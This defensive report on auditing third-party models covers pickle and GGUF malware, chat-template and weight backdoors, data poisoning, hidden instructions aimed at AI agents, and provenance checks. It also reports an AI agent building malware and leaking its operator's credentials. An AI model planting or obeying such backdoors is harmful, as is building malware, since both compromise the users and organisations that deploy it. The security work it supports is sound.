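# Auditing third-party machine-learning models before deployment

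## What arrives with a third-party model, and what can be wrong with it

A third-party machine-learning model is one that an organisation deploys but someone else trained or modified. Its core is its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes. A large language model has billions of them, and nobody can work out its behaviour by reading them the way a programmer reads source code. An organisation therefore needs other evidence to decide whether to trust the model.

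An audit is a judgement of such evidence against stated criteria. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. They separate verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true (for example, that a file is the one the developer published), from evaluation, which measures or analyses a property (for example, how often a model writes insecure code). Their proposal concerns developers of the most capable closed models and leaves out companies that only deploy what others built. Such a company can use the definition but has to supply its own criteria. These need to be specific enough to check, for example that the file's hash, a short fingerprint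 computed from its contents, equals the one the publisher posted.

Outsiders can examine open-weight models more closely than any others, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Use of these models grew fast in 2026. At Vercel, whose gateway passes requests from applications to models, their share of token traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.) One company's traffic is at best a rough guide to the industry. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, attributes the growth to lower costs, data privacy and greater control.

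*Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the security company ProjectDiscovery, which names Qwen, Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss among the popular model families. Microsoft offers Nvidia's Nemotron models to its cloud customers (Microsoft, 2026). Kimi, a Chinese model, drew enough attention that Nvidia and Microsoft afterwards led a call for open-weight models, as *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reported in July. The same month, Hugging Face, a hub that hosts more than three million models, ran Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyse an attack on its systems. According to AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?*, the safety guardrails of other models had stopped them from processing the attack code, and running GLM-5.2 locally kept the attack data in-house.

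### The forms in which a model arrives

In the simplest case, an organisation downloads the model's full weights (every number in the model), usually with some configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The organisation can then scan the files, compare hashes, study the weights, search for hidden triggers and run the model on any input.

The downloaded model is often a fine-tune, meaning a base model that another party has trained further. If the organisation can get the base model from its original publisher, it can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tune's and study only what the other party changed. This method misses any flaw already present in the base model, because it cancels out in the subtraction. It also fails if the uploader named the wrong base model.

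An adapter is a small set of added matrices that changes a base model without replacing its weights. The usual type, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; if B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter holds 131,072, less than 1% as many. The auditor can read the change directly from the adapter, but must still test it together with the base model, because an adapter does nothing by itself. Some uploaders merge the adapter, adding BA to W and publishing the sum as full weights. Isolating the change then requires the original base weights.

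With access through an interface only, the organisation sends inputs to a provider's servers and receives outputs. No model file reaches its machines, so no file can run malicious code there. But the organisation also has no hash to compare and no weights to study, and the provider can replace the model after the audit. Microsoft lists the need for model files among the limits of its scanner for hidden triggers. However, Markovic (2026) explains in *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* that closed models frequently come with the provider's guardrails and security monitoring, while open-weight models often arrive as bare files.

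| What arrives | File scan | Check of origin | Weight analysis | Trigger search | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Yes | Yes, if the publisher posted a hash or signature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune of a known base | Yes | Yes, for both models | Yes, including comparison with the base | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter | Yes | Yes, for adapter and base | Yes, on the added matrices alone | Yes, with the base loaded | Yes |
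| Interface only | No | Provider's word | No | Only by trying inputs | Yes |

### Four kinds of fault

Code hidden in the files is the most familiar problem. Microsoft points out that a language model consists of weights and the code that runs them, and that an attacker can tamper with either. Malware in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the model, before anyone queries it. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence. Checking the model's answers doesn't help, since they may be perfectly good even when the files contain malware.

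The model an organisation receives may not be the one named on the label, because somebody may have modified, repackaged or redistributed it after it left the developer. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, announced in Scovetta's *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026), that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its task performance intact. A buyer who looks only at task scores would therefore miss the change. According to Markovic, the companies advise establishing where a model came from before testing how it behaves.

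A backdoor, which some sources call a trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition, called the trigger. The trigger is often a phrase, but ProjectDiscovery's researchers point out that it could also be a customer's name or a future date. Because the backdoor is in the model's weights, there is no malicious program for a malware scanner to find.

Training can leave a model with unplanned faults, such as a tendency to make mistakes or a susceptibility to manipulation, even when no attacker is involved. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), researchers at Cisco attacked eight open-weight models, including Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss-20b, and found all of them easy to manipulate. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts. Behavioural tests suit unplanned faults well because any tester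 who tries the right inputs can expose them.

These faults are independent. A file can be free of malware and carry its developer's genuine signature while the model inside has a backdoor.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

Suppose a company uses a coding model to write configuration files. When asked to connect the billing service to its database, the model correctly names the host db.corp.example. But if the request also contains the phrase "per the autumn migration plan", the model writes db-corp.example, a machine controlled by an attacker. The two names differ by one character. If the attacker's machine passes the traffic on to the real database, the service works and nobody receives an error message.

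Suppose the company tests the model on 5,000 coding tasks before accepting it, and none contains the trigger phrase. The model will score the same as a clean one. Even if a task did contain the phrase, the test might miss the fault, because a grader that only checks whether the configuration is valid would mark the altered version correct. To catch the fault, the tester must both include the trigger and check the part of the output that it changes.

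Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, give the definition in symbols. For an input x, a trigger T and an output y, the model's probabilities are

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t the attacker's target behaviour. Every score from a test set without T is a measurement of p_b alone. More tests of the same sort make that measurement more precise and add nothing about p_t.

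Guessing the trigger is impractical if the guess must be exact. The vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five tokens. At a million guesses a second, trying them all would take around a billion years. The guess does not always have to be exact, though. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a single token out of five activated the backdoor about half the time in one very small model, though other models were less sensitive. Partial matches help a directed search much more than they help a routine test suite, and an attacker has good reason to pick a trigger that routine tests will not contain. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its glossary of attacks on machine learning that a trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the odd behaviour would make users suspicious.

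ProjectDiscovery built a working backdoored model from an open base model, a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. Its researchers started with a model of 1.5 billion parameters (in effect, weights), moved up to 7 billion and ran the result in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The model answered requests normally unless the trigger appeared, in which case it handed over project credentials. The researchers had trained into the model only a web address from which to fetch the malicious instructions, so whoever controls that address can change the attack months after deployment without changing the weights.

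### Data poisoning and other routes into the weights

ProjectDiscovery had full control of the model it modified, but an attacker can change a model's behaviour with much less. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in training data so that the model learns an unwanted behaviour. Language models learn from text that developers collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a well-meaning user may include poisoned data in a training set by accident.

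Earlier research assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, so the attack looked less practical as models grew. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of data was 20 tokens per parameter, but some of the smaller models got half or double that. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each training set. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

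The researchers measured success by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a working backdoor. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The same held in fine-tuning, where the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

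The figure of 250 may not hold for other behaviours or larger models. Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, and swapping one host name for another may take more examples or fewer. The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, while Gillin puts the largest open-weight models of 2026 at nearly 3 trillion. Even so, the result means that we can't assume a large volume of clean data protects a big model. It also means that an honest developer can publish a backdoored model without knowing it, in which case a valid signature proves only that the file is the one the developer meant to publish.

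Attackers can plant a backdoor in a model without touching its training data. Microsoft researchers did this by editing a handful of dormant neurons, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) can lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's machine, a particular worry with coding agents, which act on what the model writes.

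Further training after the download does not reliably remove a backdoor, so it is no substitute for detection. In a 2024 study of backdoored models, which they called "sleeper agents", Hubinger and colleagues tried the standard safety-training methods of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived all three, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. However, Souly and colleagues found that one of their backdoors, which switched the model's language from English to German, weakened slowly under further training on clean data. Persistence therefore seems to depend on both the backdoor and the training.

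### How to read a detector's results

Most backdoor detectors give each model a suspicion score, and the auditor has to choose a threshold above which a model counts as suspect. Suppose an auditor tries a detector on ten models, knowing that five have a backdoor. The backdoored models score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The clean ones score 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1.

With the threshold at 0.45, the detector flags four of the five backdoored models and one of the five clean ones. Its true positive rate, the share of backdoored models it flags, is 80%, and its false positive rate, the share of clean models it flags, is 20%. At a threshold of 0.65, it flags no clean models but misses two backdoored ones. At 0.25, it flags all five backdoored models but also two clean ones.

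The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it, ROC-AUC, equals the probability that the detector scores a random tampered model above a random clean one. The ten models form 25 pairs of one tampered and one clean model, and the tampered model scores higher in 22 of them, so the ROC-AUC is 22/25, or 0.88. Random guessing would give about 0.5, and a perfect detector would get 1. The US government's TrojAI programme ran similar comparisons on far larger collections of models.

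A detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.88 can still raise mostly false alarms when tampered models are rare. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor and the detector keeps its true positive rate of 80% and false positive rate of 20%, it will flag 8 of the 10 backdoored models and 198 of the 990 clean ones, so about 96% of its alarms will be false. For an organisation that screens many models, the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate matters more than the ROC-AUC.

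## Scans of model files, and what has been found on public hubs

A model file can carry malware because some file formats let whoever made the file write the instructions that a program runs to load the weights. A file scan checks for malicious instructions before anyone loads the model. It takes seconds and needs no graphics processor, so an organisation can scan every download.

### Why loading a model can run code

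Most machine-learning software uses Python, whose built-in format for saving objects is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object when it loads the file. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call it with arguments stored in the file. Legitimate models need both, for example to call the library function that turns stored bytes into a matrix of weights. But the format puts almost no limit on which functions a file can call, so an attacker can make it call one that runs operating-system commands. These commands run while the model loads, with the permissions of the user who loaded it.

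*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about pickle back to 2011. Researchers have since found pickle models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or give an attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of numbers, such as a weight matrix). The rest of the file contains the numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loader only copies numbers into memory. GGUF, a 2023 format that is popular for running language models on ordinary computers, also stores weights as plain data, but the file contains other things too.

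Pickle is still common. In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar popularity threshold to 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and found pickle in 9.3%. New models seem to have largely moved to other formats, but the second study left out older repositories, so it doesn't show that the old files are gone. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it, so an auditor should check which file the deployment will load as well as which formats the repository offers.

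### How a scanner decides

A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. It compares the functions that the file imports with a fixed list. With a blocklist of dangerous functions, the scanner misses any that its makers didn't think of. An allowlist of safe functions works better against new attacks because the scanner flags everything else, but that includes clean models that use an unfamiliar library.

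Both kinds of list classify functions by name, but the same function can be harmless in one file and malicious in another. Python's getattr, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Image-recognition models of the YOLO family use it to rebuild themselves on loading, but an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 21 of the pickle files in Qin and colleagues' sample "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found nothing malicious; most were YOLO models. The scanner had put a milder "caution" label on another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a valid scan result, which is so many that the label gives users little to act on.

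PyTorch includes a loader that blocks any file that breaks its allowlist. This is safer than a warning, but it also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) contained a model that the loader would block. Some libraries switch the loader off so that their models keep working. The researchers' tool, PickleBall, creates a separate allowlist for each library from its source code. It loaded 79.8% of 252 clean models and blocked all 84 malicious ones.

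### Is a scanner good enough to be a gate?

*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study for the security training organisation SANS Institute, examined whether static analysis could serve as a "certification gate" for pickle-based models moving from a public hub into a company's internal registry. Nice built a controlled collection of clean and poisoned files, using three common ways of saving a model and several families of high-risk instructions. Nice then inspected the files with four tools: pickletools, which lists the raw instructions; Fickling, which translates them back into readable code; and the model scanners ModelScan and PickleScan.

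Scanning before loading could detect the injected code in this collection, but the tools disagreed. Some flagged too many clean models, and others missed poisoned files in a particular format. Nice concluded that a pass/fail policy that relies on a single tool is brittle.

Qin and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They tested three of these tools and their own scanner, DITTO, on 959 clean and 92 malicious files. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could process.

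| Scanner | Method | Files processed (of 1,051) | Clean files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Traces how functions are used | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% |

The files that a scanner can't process matter as much as its errors. ModelScan passed seven of the 92 malicious files as safe. Its miss rate of 8.4% implies that it processed about 83 of them, so it gave no verdict on about nine and caught 76, or 83% of the total. PickleScan's perfect score also leaves out seven malicious files, which none of the three older scanners could process. The makers of these files had packed them so that PyTorch or another library would find the pickle instructions inside but a scanner would not.

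A gate must therefore treat an unfinished scan as a failure. This is easy to automate with ModelAudit, an open-source scanner that covers more than 30 file formats. According to Promptfoo's *Model Scanning*, ModelAudit returns 0 when it finds no problem, 1 when it finds something to review, and 2 when the scan fails or is inconclusive. A script that stops only on code 1 would admit every file the scanner couldn't read.

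Fickling performed very poorly in the table, but Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reported that the tool caught every malicious file in its maker's own test and passed 99% of the clean ones. The allowlist probably explains much of the difference. Qin and colleagues describe the default list as permitting only a few basic Python types, while Trail of Bits presented a version adapted to machine learning. A company that adopts such a tool should first measure its false positive rate on models it already trusts.

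DITTO did best because it checks what a file does with a function. It uses the real machine-learning library to find the pickle instructions, then simulates them without performing any import or call. A language model is then used to classify the relevant steps as part of normal loading or not. DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious files, mostly harmless demonstrations of an attack, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no errors. An attacker could also plant text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood this in a preliminary test, but its developers don't rule out that a cleverer attempt would work.

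New scanners also tend to score highest on their makers' own data. *SafePickle* (2026) trained a classifier on features of pickle instructions and tested it on 727 files from Hugging Face. The classifier reached an F1 score of 90%, compared with 7% to 63% for existing scanners. (F1 combines the share of malicious files caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) Its score fell to 81% on the files that Kellas and colleagues had collected.

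### Custom loading code

A repository with safetensors weights can still run code on the user's machine. Some models have a design that the standard libraries don't support, so their publishers supply Python files that define it. If the user sets the trust_remote_code option, these files run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. Well-known models have worked this way, including DeepSeek-R1.

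*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%) and in 4.65% of those on ModelScope, another hub. The researchers traced which Python files could run during loading and ran four scanners on the repositories, including PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit. Because these scanners are built mainly to inspect model files, they flagged nothing in the code that runs on loading. A clean result from them is therefore not evidence that the Python files stored with the weights are safe.

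General-purpose code analysers did flag weaknesses. Bandit, for example, found at least one in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. But 78% of its findings were assert statements, a common and mostly harmless way of checking a condition, so the 7.7% figure is weak evidence of how many repositories are hostile.

On November 24, 2026, the security company JFrog described a fake Llama model on Hugging Face whose configuration file pointed to a credential stealer, which would run before the software read any weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent had built the model and, while testing it, published its operator's API key and database password. A later upload from the same account contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The hub disabled all 13 repositories the same day,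 and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

The simplest defence is to leave trust_remote_code off and accept only models that a standard library can load without custom code. If the organisation needs a model that requires custom code, someone has to review that code like any other third-party software and pin the exact version, so that the publisher's later changes aren't loaded.

### Chat templates and leftover bytes

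Chat templates are another kind of code that comes with a model. A template turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives, marking which parts come from the user and which from the system. Most templates are small programs written in Jinja2 that run every time the model answers. GGUF files carry the template inside the file, while safetensors models usually have it in a separate text file.

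A chat template can contain conditions, so it can hold a backdoor even when the model's weights are clean. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026) altered templates to add hidden instructions whenever the user's message contained a trigger phrase. Across the 18 models they tested, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% with the trigger present, and they measured no loss without it. Hugging Face's automated scans flagged none of the altered files. A filter on the user's message can't catch the added instructions either, because they are not part of that message.

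Such a backdoor is much easier to find than one in the weights, because a template is readable text and an auditor can compare it with the original. There are also few originals to track. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in more than 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, an average of nearly 600 files per template. Elliott (2026), in *The Program You Never Read*, recommends comparing the template byte for byte with a known good copy. Reading it on screen is not enough, because instructions can be written in invisible characters. The auditor also has to take the template from the downloaded file, since the hub's web page may display a different one.

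The software that runs the template needs a separate check. Elliott describes a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a popular library for running GGUF models, that let a malicious template run commands on the computer. Running templates in a restricted environment prevents this, but a template can still give the model hidden instructions.

GGUF files can also contain extra data after the model's weights. The header and the list of tensors determine where the weights end, and the software that runs the model ignores everything after that point, so an attacker can store a complete program there without affecting the model. A scanner can find it by calculating where the last tensor should end and comparing that position with the file's size. This also catches compressed programs, which antivirus software may not recognise. Safetensors files don't have this problem because the loader rejects any file whose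 declared tensors don't fill it exactly.

### The census of November 2026

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026 found five malicious models, all in GGUF format and from two accounts. Two had Windows malware after the last tensor that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. The account that uploaded them later changed their chat templates so that the model's answers would begin with a command that would start the malware if the user ran it. The other three had chat templates with hidden instructions telling AI agents to download and run a script.

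Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of the five models by November 27. The title of Düzgün's report calls these downloads "victims", but one person may download a model several times, and someone who downloads a file may never run the command.

Five in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 650,000, but most of those repositories contain no GGUF file and so could not have held this kind of attack. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 have GGUF files, which makes the rate about one in 45,000. The risk to a particular user also depends on what they download. Both models with Windows malware were advertised as "uncensored", and a company that takes its models only from the original developers would have been unlikely to encounter them.

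The census recorded what was online on a single day, so its count is bound to be lower than a count of uploads. It could not include the 13 repositories that JFrog had reported, because Hugging Face had disabled them two days earlier. The two models with Windows malware went up on November 22 and 24, so a scan a week earlier would have missed them. Their owner changed the templates on the day of the scan. Kellas and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the rate of malicious models uploaded to Hugging Face rose fivefold in one year.

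Removing a model from one hub doesn't remove copies hosted elsewhere. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported on November 29 that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but that an identical copy of one file was still available on Ollama, another source of models, where it had 173 downloads.

More importantly, the census covered only hostile content around the weights. It would not have counted ProjectDiscovery's coding model, whose backdoor is in the weights, so it does not estimate how many public models have such backdoors.

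### Checking the network definition

An attacker can also hide a behaviour in a model's architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations that use the weights), for example by adding an extra path through the network that matters only for certain inputs. TrojAI, the US intelligence community's research programme on backdoors, left such attacks out of its experiments because they are easier to discover than changes to the weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes verifying the network definition on receipt as "relatively straightforward". Most models follow well-known published architectures, so a supplier should have to justify any deviation.

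For a typical language model, the auditor can begin with the configuration file, which gives the number of layers, their width and the size of the vocabulary. These should match the published design or, for a fine-tune, the base model. They also determine which tensors the weights file should contain. If the configuration specifies 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the table that turns tokens into numbers should measure 32,000 by 4,096, and there should be no weights for a 33rd layer. With safetensors, the auditor can read every tensor's name and shape from the header without loading the model.

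Matching tensors do not rule out an added operation, because the operation may need no weights of its own. The auditor also has to confirm that the deployment will use the standard library's implementation of the architecture. Some other formats, such as ONNX, store the network's operations in the model file, so the auditor has to compare those operations too.

The check is hardest for models with custom code. Many of them need custom code because their design is new, so the supplier's own description may be the only thing to compare the code with. Even if the two match perfectly, the check does not examine the values of the weights.

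## Evidence of where a model came from

A model's provenance is the documented, checkable history of where it came from and who changed it. An organisation needs this history because scanning every file of a model may not show who trained it. Publishers can supply the history as signed records. If the records are missing or doubtful, statistical tests on the model's weights or outputs can confirm part of it.

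### Hashes, signatures and build records

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. So if the hash of a downloaded file matches the one the developer computed, the file is identical to the developer's. The European standards body ETSI requires developers to publish hashes for this reason. But Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that the value of this check depends on how the buyer verifies that the expected hash came from the developer. An attacker who can replace a file on a download page can often replace the hash printed beside it.

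A digital signature ties the hash to an identity. The developer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Only someone with the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key.

A model usually consists of several files, and an attacker could replace the tokenizer without changing the weights. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced a format, OMS, for signing all the files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists each of the model's files with its hash and contains one signature covering the whole list. To verify a model, the buyer's software first checks the signature, then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the listed one. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025),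 a guide from the industry coalition CoSAI, a single mismatch makes the signature invalid. The guide recommends verifying right after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model.

The buyer also has to check whose signature it is. OMS accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create, so an impostor can put a mathematically valid signature on a doctored model. IBM tells users of its Granite models to confirm that the signer was granite.preview@ibm.com. Someone who steals a signing key can also sign malicious files in the owner's name. OMS therefore also supports Sigstore, a service that issues short-lived certificates tied to the signer's online account, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

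A signed build record adds information about how the model was made. In CoSAI's template, the signer attests that a particular process produced the model from particular inputs, such as a base model, a dataset and a version of the training code, each with its hash. The software industry already uses such records under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of security guidelines. If a dataset later turns out to be poisoned, a company with build records can find out which of its models used it. However, the record is still the builder's own statement, and a buyer can rarely check it by repeating the training, as they could by rebuilding software that has a reproducible build.

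A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the model behaves well, and it does not cover anything that happened before the signing. CoSAI warns that a malicious insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing at both points.

Signatures make impersonation harder. In 2023 researchers uploaded a doctored model, PoisonGPT, under a name that resembled the original developer's. Google (2023) argued that with signing, such a model would either fail verification or be traceable to the attacker. This works only if publishers sign their models and buyers insist on signatures. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. IBM still calls its signatures experimental.

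### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists what went into a product. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, by the developer ralphbean, describes a model's bill of materials as an inventory of components, training datasets, foundation models (the base models it builds on) and software dependencies. The publisher fills in the entries. SPDX and CycloneDX are two common formats. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that both record a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. A publisher can sign the finished document, but the signature proves only who wrote it.

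A buyer can check some entries much better than others.

| Entry | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|
| Files and their hashes | Recompute the hashes |
| Software dependencies | Compare them with the code and configuration files |
| Base model | Compare the weights, or run a test of derivation |
| Training datasets | Inspect them if they are public, but rarely confirm that the developer used them and nothing else |
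| Test scores, if listed | Run the tests again |

The training data is the hardest entry to check and the one that matters most for data poisoning. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, so even a fully accurate list of datasets could fail to show that one of them had been poisoned.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

Comparing a fine-tune with its base model is useful only if the publisher has named the right base. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) presents a way to check this from the weights. The null hypothesis is that the two models started training from independent random weights. Two models that did so therefore count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was trained to imitate the other's outputs.

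One test of whether one model was fine-tuned from another relies on the numbering of their hidden units. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and each unit computes one number from the layer's input. Renumbering the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change what the layer computes, so in two independent models, unit 57 of one is no more likely to resemble unit 57 of the other than to resemble any other unit. Fine-tuning normally preserves the numbering, so unit 57 of a fine-tuned model should still resemble unit 57 of its base model.

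The simplest version of the test shuffles the units of one model 99 times and measures the distance between the two models' weights after each shuffle. If the distance in the original order is smaller than in all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. (A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true.) Smaller p-values would need more shuffles, so the researchers also devised a faster version. For each layer, it pairs every unit of one model with a unit of the other so that the pairs are as similar as possible overall. It then computes the Spearman rank correlation

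r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units in the layer and d is the difference between the two unit numbers in a pair. If every unit's partner has the same number, r is 1. For independent models it should be near 0. A standard formula converts r into a p-value, and another combines the p-values of all the layers.

The researchers tried the test on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, including Llama 2 and Llemma, a model that had received 750 billion tokens of further training. For the related pairs the paper lists individually, the p-values were too small for the computer to represent. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was related to Llama 2-70B.

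An uploader can hide a model's origin from this test by renumbering the units after fine-tuning, which doesn't affect the model's performance. The researchers therefore built a second test. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, and renumbering has to move both sets together or the model's output changes. The second test pairs the units of the two models twice, once using each set, and checks whether the pairings agree. It separated all the related pairs of models from the unrelated ones and still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. It also identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had reused in the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

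However, there is no proof that the second test's p-values are valid. They were as expected across the 141 unrelated pairs. But when the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starts, one of the four checkpoints they compared gave a p-value of 0.027, which would be a false alarm at the usual 5% threshold.

A positive result shows that two models are related, but not which came first or whether one is the parent of the other, since two fine-tunes of the same base are also related. It also isn't evidence about safety, because a fine-tune of Llama 2 with a backdoor is still related to Llama 2. For an auditor, the test is mainly useful for catching a wrong label before comparing the weights.

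### Testing derivation from outputs alone

If the weights are unavailable, the auditor can compare the models' outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give the same short random prompts to the suspected child, the suspected parent and a set of unrelated control models. They measure the share of prompts on which the child chooses the same next token as each of the other models. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the child agrees with the parent no more often than with that control. They conclude that the child derives from the parent only if they reject the null hypothesis for every control.

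Suppose the child agrees with the alleged parent on 400 of 1,000 prompts, and with the most similar of ten controls on 340. A z-test divides the difference between the two shares by its standard error, which gives 0.06/0.0216 = 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.003. The other nine controls agree with the child less often, so their p-values are smaller. Running ten tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so the researchers use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/10, the next at most 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. All ten pass here, so the test reports that the child was derived from the alleged parent.

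On two collections with more than 600 models in total, the method found 80–90% of the real derivations (recall), and 90–95% of the derivations it reported were real (precision). These results used 3,000 prompts per model, but 500 gave similar accuracy when they were chosen because the known models tend to disagree on them.

On the more varied collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. With more data, the test detects smaller similarities, some of which have causes other than derivation, such as similar training data. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four random controls, precision on this collection fell below 10%. Precision was close to 100% when the auditor already had a particular parent in mind, as with a labelled fine-tune.

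Nikolić and colleagues did not test the method against someone who alters a model's outputs to hide its origin. Outputs can be misleading even when no one has altered them. In Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues' comparison, CodeLlama's predictions differed more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than the predictions of two unrelated models did. An auditor who has the weights should therefore use them.

Other researchers have tried to get stronger guarantees from a model's outputs. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly selects models that are significantly more similar to the target than expected, until none remain. The resulting set has at least a chosen probability of including all the true relatives. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gives exact tests of whether a model or a text is independent of a given developer's model.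 The tests require the developer's training data, which few developers release, so usually only the developer can run them.

### Testing whether an interface serves the promised model

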